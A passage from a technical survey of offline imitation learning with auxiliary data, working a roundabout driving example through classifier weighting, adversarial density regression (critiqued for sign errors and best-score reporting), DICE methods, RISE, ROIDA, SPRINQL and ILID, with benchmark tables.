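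All of this learning is online, with 1 to 30 million steps in the simulator. An offline learner could multiply the same two scores, but the experiments do not show whether that would help. It would not help in the roundabout example, because D is missing from the demonstrations and both scores would be low for it.

### A regularizer for severe class imbalance

When auxiliary records outnumber demonstrations by β to one and each record counts once, the best classifier is

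d = p_E / (p_E + β p_U).

With β = 10 this gives the 0.21 and 0.17 calculated earlier for A and B. Yoon and Seo argue that imbalance distorts the classifier in this way, and that with few demonstrations training is also unstable, especially at the start. In May 2026 they proposed adding a penalty to the loss,

λ E[(d(s, a) − p̂_E / (p̂_E + p̂_U))²],

which pulls the output towards an estimate of the balanced optimum. For each data set, the estimated density p̂ is the product of two parts. A policy cloned from that data set alone gives the density of the action, and a mixture of bell-shaped distributions gives the density of the state.

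A larger λ pulls the output more strongly toward the balanced value, which is 0.73 for A. In the roundabout example, suppose the density estimates match the recorded frequencies and the penalty is averaged over all 110 records. The output for A then rises from 0.21 to 0.38 with λ = 1, and to 0.64 with λ = 10. Yoon and Seo use λ = 1 for the first 10,000 training steps and then reduce it gradually, because they expect the approximate densities to help most early in training.

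Imbalance alone does not require a new penalty. Averaging the loss over each data set separately, as Xu and colleagues do, removes the factor β, and d/(1 − d) can also be corrected afterwards if both counts are known. The regularizer is therefore justified mainly by its second purpose, which is to stabilize the classifier when demonstrations are few. It replaces a hard label of 0 or 1 with a graded target, so an auxiliary record that resembles the expert's behaviour no longer has a target of zero.

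Yoon and Seo measured the classifier's loss on evaluation data, with a million auxiliary records and varying numbers of expert records. The regularized classifier converged faster and more steadily, most visibly when the imbalance was large. They then added the penalty to the classifier in Li and colleagues' weighted cloning method and trained on 10,000 expert records. These are the normalized scores of the resulting policies.

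| Robot | Without the regularizer | With the regularizer |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The gains are between 3 and 6 points on every robot, with reported uncertainties of about 1 point. This is good evidence for a modest improvement on simulated robots. It is less informative about very small expert data sets, since 10,000 records amount to ten trajectories of 1,000 steps.

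(Anyone implementing the method should check the main loss. As printed, it multiplies the auxiliary term by an extra density ratio, which would move the optimum to p_E²/(p_E² + p_U²), or 0.88 for A. The version in the appendix has the intended optimum.)

The target is only as accurate as the two density estimates. The expert estimate uses only the demonstrations, so it has the same difficulty with rare actions such as D as any other density model. Yoon and Seo also assume that the auxiliary data cover states missing from the demonstrations, and do so fairly evenly. They warn that the method may not suit environments that confine every trajectory to a small set of states. A queue at a single give-way line is such an environment.

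## Adversarial density regression: the method, its derivation and its results

Adversarial density regression, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in January 2025, fits one density model to the demonstrations and another to the auxiliary data, whereas a classifier estimates the ratio of the two densities directly. It compares the two densities at each record and uses the result to weight that record in cloning. Training needs no rewards, value function or simulator, yet the reported scores are well above those of methods that learn from the true rewards. However, the printed equations would not produce the behaviour that the paper describes, and much of the advantage disappears when all methods are compared on the same kind of score.

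### Two density models

Both models estimate the density of an action given the state, so an expert action does not receive a low density just because its state is rare. Each model is a variational autoencoder whose hidden variable takes one of 4,096 learned values. Zhang and colleagues train the models for 100,000 steps and then freeze them.

Call the expert model P* and the auxiliary model P̂. A few demonstrations are not much data for fitting P*, so Zhang and colleagues add an adversarial term,

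J = E_E[σ(P*(a | s))] − E_U[σ(P*(a | s))],

where E_E is an average over the demonstrations, E_U an average over the auxiliary data, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Raising J increases the expert density on demonstrated actions and lowers it on auxiliary ones. The auxiliary model did well enough without such a term.

Like a classifier, the adversarial term treats all the auxiliary data as non-expert. It raises the density of action A overall, because A makes up 80% of the demonstrations and only 30% of the auxiliary records. D appears only in the auxiliary data, so the term lowers its density along with C's.

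The sign of the term is wrong in print. The full loss for the expert model is

−(evidence lower bound) + λJ, with λ = 1,

and training minimizes it, so it lowers J instead of raising it. Suppose one model gives A, B, C and D densities of 0.79, 0.19, 0.01 and 0.01, while another gives C a density of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. J is 0.10 for the first model and −0.11 for the second, so minimizing J favours the model that takes the expert for a reckless driver.

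The mistake has little effect in this example. If the evidence lower bound is exact, its part of the loss is 0.52 for the first model and 4.61 for the second. That part outweighs the adversarial term, whatever the term's sign.

### The weighted regression

The policy is supposed to move towards the expert's behaviour and away from the behaviour in the auxiliary data. Zhang and colleagues express this as a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, averaged over the states in the data:

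minimize E[KL(π ‖ P*) − KL(π ‖ P̂)].

They consider this slow to compute and replace it with a regression,

minimize E[w(s, a) ‖π(s) − a‖²], where w(s, a) = log(P̂(a | s) / P*(a | s)).

Here π(s) is the single action that the policy network outputs, and a is the recorded action. In a timing test on HalfCheetah, training with the density weights was faster than optimizing the two densities directly, especially with large batches.

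A theorem in the paper states that the two objectives are equivalent. The first half of the argument is sound. Writing out the divergences gives

KL(π ‖ P*) − KL(π ‖ P̂) = Σ π(a | s) [log π(a | s) − log P*(a | s) − log π(a | s) + log P̂(a | s)],

summed over the actions. The two log π terms cancel, which leaves

Σ π(a | s) log(P̂(a | s) / P*(a | s)).

The table shows this applied to the roundabout. The expert densities are close to the frequencies in the ten demonstrations, with a little probability moved to C and D because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

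| Action | P*, expert model | P̂, auxiliary model | w = log(P̂ / P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.64 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.91 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Lower scores are better. A policy that always takes A scores −0.97 and one that always takes C scores 3.91, so the objective favours expert-like actions, as intended. But a policy equal to P*, which copies the expert's mixture of actions, scores −0.82, worse than always taking A. Without the log π terms, the objective does not reward variety, so the best policy puts all its probability on one action.

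The error comes next, when the proof replaces the probability π(a | s) with the squared error ‖π(s) − a‖². The two move in opposite directions, since a policy that gives the recorded action a high probability has a small error on it. For a bell-shaped policy of fixed width v, for example,

log π(a | s) = constant − ‖π(s) − a‖² / (2v²).

The replacement therefore needs a minus sign, which is missing from the printed theorem. With the weights in the table, an error on a C record adds a lot to the loss and an error on an A record lowers it, so the regression moves the policy towards C and away from A.

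If we again represent each action by its peak acceleration (0 m/s² for D, 1 for B, 2 for A and 3 for C), ordinary cloning with squared error outputs the average over all 110 records, 2.16 m/s². The printed weights raise the output to 2.90 m/s², close to C's value.

Reversing the sign alone would not fix the method. The corrected weights are positive for A and B but strongly negative for C and D, and they add up to −174 over the 110 records. A squared error with a negative total weight has no minimum, so the loss keeps falling as the output moves away from every recorded acceleration, until the output reaches the car's limit. Weights that are never negative, such as the density ratio, avoid this problem.

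Methods can also use poor records without pushing the policy away from them. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh et al., 2025) applies temporal-difference learning, which estimates future reward, to lower-quality records to steer the policy towards states with high reward.

These points apply to the equations as printed, and the code may differ. Zhang and colleagues write that the weight makes the policy mimic expert decisions and diverge from suboptimal ones, as it would with the opposite sign. The paper also contains slips that clearly did not affect the experiments. Its formula for the normalized score subtracts the expert's score instead of the random policy's, which would give an expert a score of 0, but the results tables evidently use the standard formula. The paper also omits a logarithm from its formula for estimating density by importance sampling.

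### An upper bound that amounts to plain cloning

For most tasks, Zhang and colleagues do not minimize the weighted regression itself. They take a batch of records and minimize

E[w] × E[‖π(s) − a‖²],

the average weight times the average error. They describe this as an upper bound on the weighted regression and use it to counter what they see as a tendency of cloning to overestimate the recorded pairs.

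They derive the bound from Cauchy's inequality, but that inequality says something else. With e for the squared error, it gives

(E[w e])² ≤ E[w²] × E[e²].

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[w] × E[e] is an upper bound only if the covariance is zero or negative. In the roundabout example, the covariance is positive for a policy that outputs A's acceleration, because the policy makes no error on A, which has a low weight, and larger errors on C and D, which have high weights. The weighted regression then equals 2.55, which exceeds its supposed upper bound of 1.47.

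The change has a large effect on training. E[w] does not depend on the policy, so the gradient of the new objective is

E[w] × (gradient of the ordinary cloning loss).

Every record in a batch has the same influence, whether it is an A record or a C record. The density models affect only the length and direction of the step for the batch as a whole, so this is plain cloning with a variable step size. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, would cancel part of that variation.

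Whether the policy moves towards or away from the recorded actions depends on the mix of records. Over the auxiliary data, the average of log(P̂/P*) equals KL(P̂ ‖ P*) if P̂ is accurate, which is never negative. At the roundabout the average is 1.83 over the auxiliary records and 1.58 over all 110, so nearly every batch of 64 would move the policy towards the recorded actions. Over the ten demonstrations alone the average is −0.90, so a batch of only demonstrations would push the policy away from the expert.

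According to the hyperparameter table, Zhang and colleagues used this objective for every selected task except HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. If the code follows the paper, plain cloning produced nearly all of the paper's results.

### The theoretical guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also bound the difference in value between the learned policy and the expert. With rewards of at most R and a discount factor γ, the bound is

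(R / (1 − γ)) TV(d*, d_data) + (2R / (1 − γ)) √(2x).

TV is the total variation distance between the state distributions of the expert and the data. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. The quantity x is the sum of a sampling error that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, a constant that depends on the state distribution, and the value that the divergence objective reaches in training.

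The bound is loose unless all of these are small. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 points. A total variation distance of 0.1 contributes 10 points, and x = 0.01 contributes another 28. Once x reaches 0.125, the second term alone is 100, so the bound gives no information.

The argument also makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that minimizing the weighted regression minimizes the divergence objective, but the sign error rules this out. The second is that the learned policy's states are at least as close to the expert's as the states in the data are. A learner that brakes late and drifts into states absent from both data sets violates this assumption. By making it, the theorem excludes much of the distribution shift that makes imitation difficult.

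### The reported scores

The locomotion experiments cover 12 D4RL tasks, with five expert trajectories per robot as demonstrations. The policy is a small network trained for a million steps. Zhang and colleagues compare adversarial density regression with seven other imitation methods, mostly using scores from the 2023 paper that introduced CEIL, one of the seven. The table lists normalized scores, summed over the four robots, for the three methods with the highest totals.

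| Auxiliary data | DemoDICE | CEIL | Adversarial density regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 337.2 | 299.1 | 426.2 |
| Medium | 241.2 | 342.5 | 305.9 |
| Medium-replay | 172.8 | 270.9 | 276.6 |
| Total | 751.2 | 912.5 | 1,008.7 |

Adversarial density regression's total is 10.5% higher than CEIL's. The abstract claims that the method outperforms all the selected imitation algorithms on these tasks, but this is true only of the total. The method comes first on four of the 12 tasks, and CEIL comes first or ties for first on six.

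Adversarial density regression's entire lead over CEIL comes from the medium-expert data, half of which is expert behaviour. Plain cloning, without weights, might do well on this data, but it is not one of the seven baselines.

On Adroit and Kitchen, where the method gets one demonstration per task, the baselines include cloning, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and OTR. IQL is an offline reinforcement learning method that uses the true rewards. OTR derives rewards from the demonstration and then runs IQL.

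| Tasks | Cloning | IQL, true rewards | IQL, OTR rewards | Adversarial density regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit, 8 tasks | 104.5 | 118.1 | 122.2 | 263.5 |
| Kitchen, 3 tasks | 154.5 | 159.8 | 150.0 | 263.1 |
| Total | 259.0 | 277.9 | 272.2 | 526.6 |

The total is 89.5% above that of IQL with true rewards, which would be striking for a method that trains without them. Much of the Adroit score comes from the pen-twirling task, where the method scores 84.4 on the cloned data and 120.6 on the human data. On the ball-moving task it scores −0.2 and 2.0, so it hardly learns that task.

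Some of the averages also come from runs with widely varying scores. The four training runs on the human hammer data scored 9.4, 13.8, 40.0 and 23.7, and those on the cloned pen data ranged from 59.1 to 110.9. The paper lists only one run for the complete Kitchen data, where the reported score is 95.0.

### What the ablations test

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran several on the locomotion tasks.

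Leaving out the adversarial term lowers the total score, which is hard to reconcile with the printed equations. Under the batch objective, better density models can change only the step size. So either the step size mattered more than expected, the difference was noise, or the code uses the weights differently from the equations.

Two other variants drop the regression and train the policy to output actions that get good scores from the density models. If the policy only maximizes P*, the full method's total is 17.3 times the variant's, so the variant averages about 5 points per task. If the policy also minimizes P̂, the ratio is 3.01, and the variant averages about 28 points per task.

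These results show that the density models are unreliable for actions outside the data. A policy free to choose any action can find actions where P* is mistakenly high, as happened with one density reward on the Ant robot in Kim and colleagues' work. Regression keeps the policy near recorded actions. Plain cloning does too, so neither comparison shows that the density weights help.

The most informative ablation compares the weighted regression with its supposed upper bound. The upper bound did better on 8 of the 12 tasks, although the hyperparameter table lists it for 11.

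Zhang and colleagues take the result as support for the bound. If the code matches the equations, the result has a different explanation, because the experiment then compares plain cloning with regression that uses reversed weights. Plain cloning does better on most tasks.

HalfCheetah medium-replay is the only task trained with the weighted regression. Its data come from the whole early part of an agent's training and contain many poor actions, so a regression that favoured the least expert-like actions should do badly. The policy scored 39.2, about the same as plain cloning on the same data. This suggests that the weights in the code either have a different sign or have little effect on this task, though one score is weak evidence.

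### Best scores and final scores

Zhang and colleagues test the policy in the simulator throughout training, then average the highest score from each run. With a million training steps and a test every thousand steps, each of these scores is the best of 1,000 test results.

The highest test result during training reflects luck as well as skill. If a policy's true score stayed at 50 throughout training and chance moved each test result with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of 1,000 independent results would be about 82 on average. Real policies change during training and the noise differs between tasks, but the bias is always upward. An offline learner also could not choose its policy this way, because finding the best point in training requires running the policy in the environment.

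Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) present *CORL*, a software library that implements ten offline methods, including plain cloning. They ran each method four times per task, with ten test episodes at each evaluation. Because some papers report the highest score and others an average of the last few, they publish both the last and the best. CORL's documentation warns that the two differ by a significant margin and that papers do not always make clear which one they use.

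Plain cloning averages 50.4 across nine locomotion tasks by final score and 70.2 by best score. This gap of nearly 20 points per task is more than twice the 8 points by which adversarial density regression beats CEIL. If CEIL's scores are not also the highest from each run, the difference in scoring could account for the whole lead.

### A comparison by the same measure

CORL's nine tasks cover three of the four robots that Zhang and colleagues used, leaving out Ant. On these tasks, adversarial density regression compares with plain cloning as follows.

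| Data set | Adversarial density regression, best | Cloning, best | Cloning, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 69.0 | 69.0 | 53.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 74.7 | 68.9 | 29.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.1 | 90.6 | 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 44.0 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 39.2 | 40.5 | 35.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 74.3 | 79.7 | 56.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 86.3 | 80.6 | 63.2 |
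| Walker2d, medium-replay | 67.3 | 48.4 | 21.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 110.1 | 110.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 74.9 | 70.2 | 50.4 |

Compared with the final scores, the method appears to beat cloning by 24.5 points. By best score, the difference is 4.7 points, and almost 90% of it comes from two tasks, Hopper with medium-expert data and Walker2d with medium-replay data. Cloning's scores vary especially widely between runs on these tasks, with standard deviations of 11.0 and 7.6, respectively. The two methods are within half a point of each other on three of the nine tasks.

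Plain cloning would also have done well against the competing methods in the paper. On the three medium-expert tasks in this table, its best scores add up to 280.3, compared with 214.1 for CEIL and 293.5 for adversarial density regression. These tasks are where adversarial density regression has its largest advantage over CEIL, and plain cloning achieves most of that advantage too.

The remaining 4.7 points may have several causes. Adversarial density regression used five expert trajectories for each robot, which the cloned policies in CORL did not have. These add at most a few thousand records to data sets of up to two million, but the records are good and make up a larger share of the small replay sets. The network, batch size, data version and number of tests per run may also differ, and more tests mean a higher maximum. Zhang and colleagues built their code on CORL, which removes some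 of these differences but not all.

So the comparison cannot prove that the density weights have no effect. A direct test would set every weight to 1 in the same code, use the same records and number of evaluations, and report the final scores. It would also show whether the five demonstrations help simply as extra training data.

In CORL, cloning only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns averages 80.7 by best score and 69.3 by final score on the same nine tasks. This selection uses the true rewards, which the imitation learner does not have on locomotion, but it shows that a good weighting method could improve on plain cloning.

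The two sources can be compared more closely on Adroit, because the single demonstration is one of the trials in the data. Zhang and colleagues quote the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and Tarasov and colleagues obtained higher scores with their own implementations.

| Total over eight Adroit tasks | As quoted by Zhang and colleagues | CORL, final | CORL, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 104.5 | 128.8 | 234.2 |
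| IQL, true rewards | 118.1 | 171.7 | 264.2 |

Adversarial density regression totals 263.5 by best score, which reduces its large lead over IQL to a tie and its lead over cloning from 159 points to 29. Most of the remaining lead over cloning comes from the two hammer tasks, where it scores 39.3 in total and cloning scores 21.5.

A tie with IQL would still be respectable for a method that uses rewards only to choose its demonstration, although cloning, which uses no rewards, comes within 12% of IQL by the same measure. Two other reward-based methods in the library, AWAC and ReBRAC, total 302.9 and 326.2.

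The Kitchen results can't be checked this way because CORL does not include those tasks. The method's 263.1 is a best score, and the competing methods' figures come from other papers or other code, so the lead of about 100 points over IQL may be partly real and partly an effect of the scoring.

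## Turning scores into a policy

Weighted cloning is the most direct way to turn scores into a policy. The learner maximizes

Σ w(s, a) log π(a | s), summed over all records,

where the weight w(s, a) is the score or some function of it. (Yue and colleagues print this formula with "min" instead of "max", which would teach the policy to avoid the best records.)

Suppose the learner knows the exact density ratio between the ten roundabout demonstrations and the 100 auxiliary records, and uses it to weight those records.

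| Action | Auxiliary records | Weight, p_E / p_U | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2.67 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20% |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These are the proportions in the demonstrations, so the learner gets the same policy as if it had ignored the auxiliary data. This holds in general, because an action's share of the weighted data is p_U × (p_E / p_U), and p_U cancels out, leaving p_E.

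Any gain must therefore come from generalizing across states. Suppose the demonstrations show a driver waiting for a cyclist 10 metres away, and an auxiliary record shows another driver waiting for one 15 metres away. Exact counting gives that record a weight of zero, because no demonstration contains the same state. A neural classifier will probably give it a high weight, which adds a training example at 15 metres. But the policy network might have extrapolated from 10 metres to 15 without that example, so the record helps only if the classifier extrapolates better than the policy does. This is plausible because recognizing a good action is often easier than producing one.

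### Importance weights and classifier weights

Li and colleagues train a classifier to separate the demonstrations from the union of both data sets. They convert its output d into a density ratio, d/(1 − d), and clone the whole union, weighting each pair by its ratio. Using the union keeps the weights bounded. The demonstrations make up 10 of the 110 roundabout records, so no ratio can exceed 11. A ratio to the auxiliary data alone would be infinite for any demonstrated pair that the auxiliary data lack.

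Under their guarantee, the 100 auxiliary records at the roundabout are equivalent to about 43 demonstrations. They would be equivalent to only one if the expert's actions were rare enough in the auxiliary data to make the coverage ratio μ_cov 100. The guarantee requires a classifier that can generalize well enough to recognize expert-like records, which exact counting cannot do.

Discriminator-Weighted Behavioural Cloning (DWBC), whose classifier also takes the policy's log-probability as an input, uses a different formula for each data set. An auxiliary record gets a weight of 1/(1 − d). A demonstration gets

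α − η / (d(1 − d)),

where η is the assumed expert share and α is a constant large enough to keep the weight positive. Since DWBC clips d to between 0.1 and 0.9, auxiliary weights range from 1.1 to 10 and no record drops out completely. If the classifier gives A 0.9, B 0.8, and C and D 0.1, C still has 13% of the auxiliary records' total weight. That is much less than its 50% share of the records, but an expert would never take it.

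Yue and colleagues tested both methods on 21 simulated tasks with 1 to 25 expert trajectories and 1,000 poor ones. Both methods averaged a normalized score of 18, compared with 9 for cloning only the demonstrations and 8 for cloning everything. The weights doubled the score but left it far below the expert's.

The weights seem to be the limiting factor. In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier with an additional expert data set, which a real learner would not have. They then cloned only the records whose density ratio exceeded a threshold, weighting each record by its ratio. This simple procedure outperformed strong offline reinforcement learning methods on D4RL's locomotion, maze and kitchen tasks.

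Training the classifier on more data can improve the weights. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) adds artificially generated data before running DWBC, because such classifiers overfit easily.

The weight can also depend on the current policy. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* trains a ranker to estimate the probability that a recorded action is better than what the current policy would do. The weight is that probability if it exceeds one half, and zero otherwise. Good but non-expert records can therefore help early in training and lose their influence as the policy improves. A second training loop adjusts the ranker so that each policy update makes the demonstrated actions more likely.

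The ranker learns from comparisons that the method assumes are true, including that any recorded action is at least as good as a random one. This assumption fails at the roundabout, where a driver who picks among the four actions at random earns an average reward of 0.75, while C earns 0.

### Matching the expert's occupancy

Weighted cloning scores each record by its own state and action, without considering what happens next. A family of methods called DICE (distribution correction estimation) instead looks for a policy that visits the same state-action pairs as the expert. DemoDICE, which Kim, Seo and colleagues published in 2022, applies this to demonstrations plus auxiliary data. It looks for an occupancy d that minimizes

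KL(d ‖ d_E) + α KL(d ‖ d_U),

where d_E is the expert's occupancy and d_U that of the combined data. The second term keeps the policy close to the data, because only there does the learner know what its actions lead to.

The learner cannot choose d freely, because some policy has to be able to produce it. The time spent in a state must match the rate at which drives start there or arrive from elsewhere:

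Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

The left sum is over actions, and the right sum is over all previous states s′ and actions a′. The starting distribution is p₀, and P is the chance that an action leads to a given state.

Define r(s, a) = log(d_E / d_U), which a classifier can estimate. Since KL(d ‖ d_E) equals KL(d ‖ d_U) minus the average of r under d, the objective becomes

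maximize E_d[r(s, a)] − (1 + α) KL(d ‖ d_U).

This is reinforcement learning with the log density ratio as the reward and a penalty for departing from the data. To handle the constraints, the method gives each state a multiplier, ν(s), which acts like a value function. Solving for d gives each record a weight proportional to

exp(e(s, a) / (1 + α)), where e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

and s′ is now the next state. Training finds ν by minimizing

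(1 − γ) E_{p₀}[ν(s)] + (1 + α) log E_U[exp(e(s, a) / (1 + α))].

Both averages come from recorded data, so the method needs no simulator. The last step is weighted cloning with the new weights.

The multipliers let the method give more weight to actions that recover from a bad state. Suppose a car has stopped past the give-way line, a state absent from the demonstrations. Two auxiliary records from that state have the same density-ratio reward of −2, but one leads back to a normal position with ν = 3, and the other leads to a worse one with ν = −3. Importance weighting would give both records the same weight, but with the multipliers, γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the first gets about 19 times the weight of the second.

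The penalty can be too strict, however. When there is only one state, as at the give-way line, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ d_E(a)^(1/(1+α)) × d_U(a)^(α/(1+α)),

a compromise between the expert and the data. Let the estimated expert densities be 0.79 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.01 each for C and D. The policy then takes C with probability 1% if α = 0, 9% if α = 1 and 36% if α = 9. The penalty asks the policy to reproduce the proportions in the data, reckless driving included, although the learner only needs to stay where it has data.

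RelaxDICE (2023) addresses this by imposing little penalty as long as the ratio d/d_U stays below a constant. A policy that takes A 80% of the time and B 20% has ratios to the combined data of 2.3 for A and 1.8 for B. If the constant is 3, the policy could drop C with almost no penalty.

SMODICE (2022) instead relaxes the match to the expert by comparing only states, not actions, so it also works when the demonstrations are videos with no record of the controls. This lets it distinguish C from D (waiting for the next gap). After D the car is still at the give-way line, where every demonstration begins, while C puts it in a gap that is too short, which no demonstration shows.

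Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* that SMODICE averaged 45 on eight locomotion data sets but only 1 on eight data sets for a simulated hand. Ghosh et al. found that DemoDICE averaged 36 over eight tasks, compared with 53 for cloning the demonstrations alone. So although matching occupancies is a more complete objective than cloning, it does not guarantee a better policy.

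Part of the shortfall may come from implementation. For stability, many methods of this kind treat the next state's value as a fixed target when they update the current one. The 2025 paper with the extra expert data shows that the weights then compare action probabilities within a state instead of occupancies, so an action can get a high weight in a state that the expert would never reach.

### Turning labels into rewards

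The learner can also attach a reward to every record and run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm. ORIL, the method from *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, does this with the reward from its positive-unlabeled classifier. It trains the policy by critic-regularized regression, a form of cloning that favours actions with high estimated value.

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses no classifier. Its method, RISE, gives every expert record a reward of 1 and every other record 0. (One line of the paper prints the expert reward as ±1, but the loss uses 1.) The value function passes these rewards back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the policy can follow the expert indefinitely has a value of 100, a state ten steps away from it about 90, and a state 100 steps away about 37.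 The policy therefore learns to take the shortest recorded route back to the expert's states.

These rewards also separate C from D, because the car can still earn the expert's rewards after D. But the 40 hidden expert records at the roundabout get a reward of 0. If the learner samples both data sets equally, the average reward is 0.73 for A and 0.67 for B, when both should be 1.

On real robot data, this basic version often failed to join useful pieces of different trajectories. The policy samples several actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest value. Because continuous states almost never repeat, the model learned a narrow range of actions for each state, which often left out the best one. RISE widens the range by penalizing the model for changing its actions abruptly between nearby states, and by copying actions between states whose camera images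 have similar features.

The study compared the methods on eight simulated combinations of task and data and three on a real robot arm. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Cloning, demonstrations | Cloning, everything | Offline RL without widening | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated combinations, average | 16% | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Lampshade assembly, real robot | 17.5% | 45% | 10% | 82.5% |
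| Cloth folding, real robot | 0% | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Attaching a table leg, real robot | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The widening accounts for most of the gain. The policy can also keep improving once it is running. In one test, the researchers sorted the policy's attempts into successes and failures, added them to the two data sets and retrained. After two rounds, success on the lampshade task rose from 20% to 60%. The researchers acknowledge that widening reduces precision, so users need to know which parts of a task can tolerate that loss.

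ROIDA, by Ghosh et al., combines rewards with weighted cloning. Its reward is log(d/(1 − d)), where d comes from a positive-unlabeled classifier and stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so the reward ranges from about −2.2 to 2.2. The policy clones all the demonstrations and any auxiliary records with a reward above 1 (d above about 0.73). A value function trained on all the records also steers the policy towards states with high future reward, so the poorer records still contribute.

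The experiments used four simulated robots with five demonstrations each and four hand tasks with 50 each. The auxiliary data for each task were 1,000 poor trajectories plus 0, 3 or 5 expert trajectories for the robots and 0, 30 or 50 for the hand. These are average normalized scores over the eight tasks, based on the last ten evaluations of each training run.

| Method | No added expert data | Middle amount | Largest amount |
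|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrations | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Cloning, everything | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| ORIL | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| DemoDICE | 33 | 37 | 39 |
| DWBC | 58 | 67 | 71 |
| ROIDA | 71 | 73 | 76 |

DWBC improves a lot when there is hidden expert data to find, and ROIDA's lead over DWBC shrinks from 13 points to 4. So ROIDA is most useful when the auxiliary data are poor or of unknown quality. ORIL's low scores show that combining a learned reward with offline reinforcement learning can do much worse than cloning.

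The value function probably explains much of ROIDA's lead, but the paper's main ablation doesn't test this because every version includes that function. Removing the weighted cloning lowered the average on the four robots from 72 to 61.

### Data in ranked quality levels

Sometimes the auxiliary data come with a rough ranking, as when a company knows which of its drivers are instructors, experienced drivers or learners. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses such a ranking without assuming that any auxiliary record is as good as the expert's.

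Their method first learns a reference reward, r̄, that reflects the ranking. If two drives have total reference rewards R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second is better is

exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For example, a difference of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training raises the probability of the known ranking while keeping rewards similar within each level. Each level's weight wᵢ is its average reference reward divided by the sum of these averages over all levels, so averages of 6, 3 and 1 would give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

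The method then looks for a reward r and a policy π that solve

max over r, min over π: Σ wᵢ Eᵢ[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − α E[(r − r̄)²],

where Eᵢ averages over level i and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The first three terms match the policy to a weighted mixture of the levels. The last keeps the learned reward close to the reference, which matters because the top level has so few records. In practice, the method rewrites the problem in terms of a value function, replaces it with a lower bound that is easier to optimize, and adds a term that discourages high value estimates.

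In the main tests, the three levels had 1,000, 10,000 and 25,000 records for simulated robots and 100, 5,000 and 10,000 for a robot arm. The lower levels came from adding noise to the expert's actions. SPRINQL averaged 67.7 over six tasks, compared with 14.6 for DWBC and 7.9 for DemoDICE. Those two methods had to treat the lower levels as one data set, so they had less information. Weighted cloning, which used SPRINQL's weights for the levels, is a fairer comparison and scored 15.4.

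The improvement therefore comes mainly from the reward and value function, not from the level weights. The method still needs many records with well-identified quality levels, and artificial noise may be easier to rank than people's varied mistakes.

### Selecting actions by where they lead

ILID, the method of Yue and colleagues, needs no value function. It keeps an action from the auxiliary data if that action leads to a state that looks like one in the demonstrations, even if the action is unusual. If a driver stops past the line, reverses and then enters the roundabout normally, ILID can keep the reversing even though no expert had to reverse.

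A classifier that sees only states first marks the expert-like states in the auxiliary data. For each marked state, ILID goes back through the same trajectory and adds the K preceding state-action pairs to a new data set. Finally, it clones three sources of data:

- the demonstrations
- auxiliary records that resemble them, with importance weights like those of Li and colleagues
- the selected pairs, but only in states that do not look like the expert's

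The last restriction stops the selected actions from competing with the expert's. Without it, training became unstable. It also means ILID would not recover D. The selection step would keep D because it leads back to the give-way line, but the cloning step would drop it because the give-way line is itself an expert state. ILID adds behaviour only in states the demonstrations don't cover, so it does not fill in rare choices in familiar states.

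Yue and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which every action has a predictable result, the expert is deterministic and optimal, and the auxiliary data contain one-step routes from unfamiliar starting states to demonstrated ones. With n_E demonstrations and n_S such routes, the imitation gap is at most

S H / (e(n_E + n_S)) + (δ + 1) √(S / (e n_E)),

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps, e about 2.718 and δ the largest difference in the expert's return between starting states. With 50 states, 200 steps, 100 demonstrations and a δ of 10, the bound approaches 4.7 points as the number of routes grows. The corresponding bound for cloning the demonstrations alone is about 37 points. In the second term, the length of the drive matters only if it affects δ, because a single good action puts the car back on a path the expert has shown.

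The average normalized scores from the 21-task test, grouped by domain, show where this helps most.

| Tasks | Cloning, demonstrations | Cloning, everything | DWBC | Importance weights | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (4) | 2 | 10 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| Simulated hand (4) | 12 | 1 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
| Mazes (3) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
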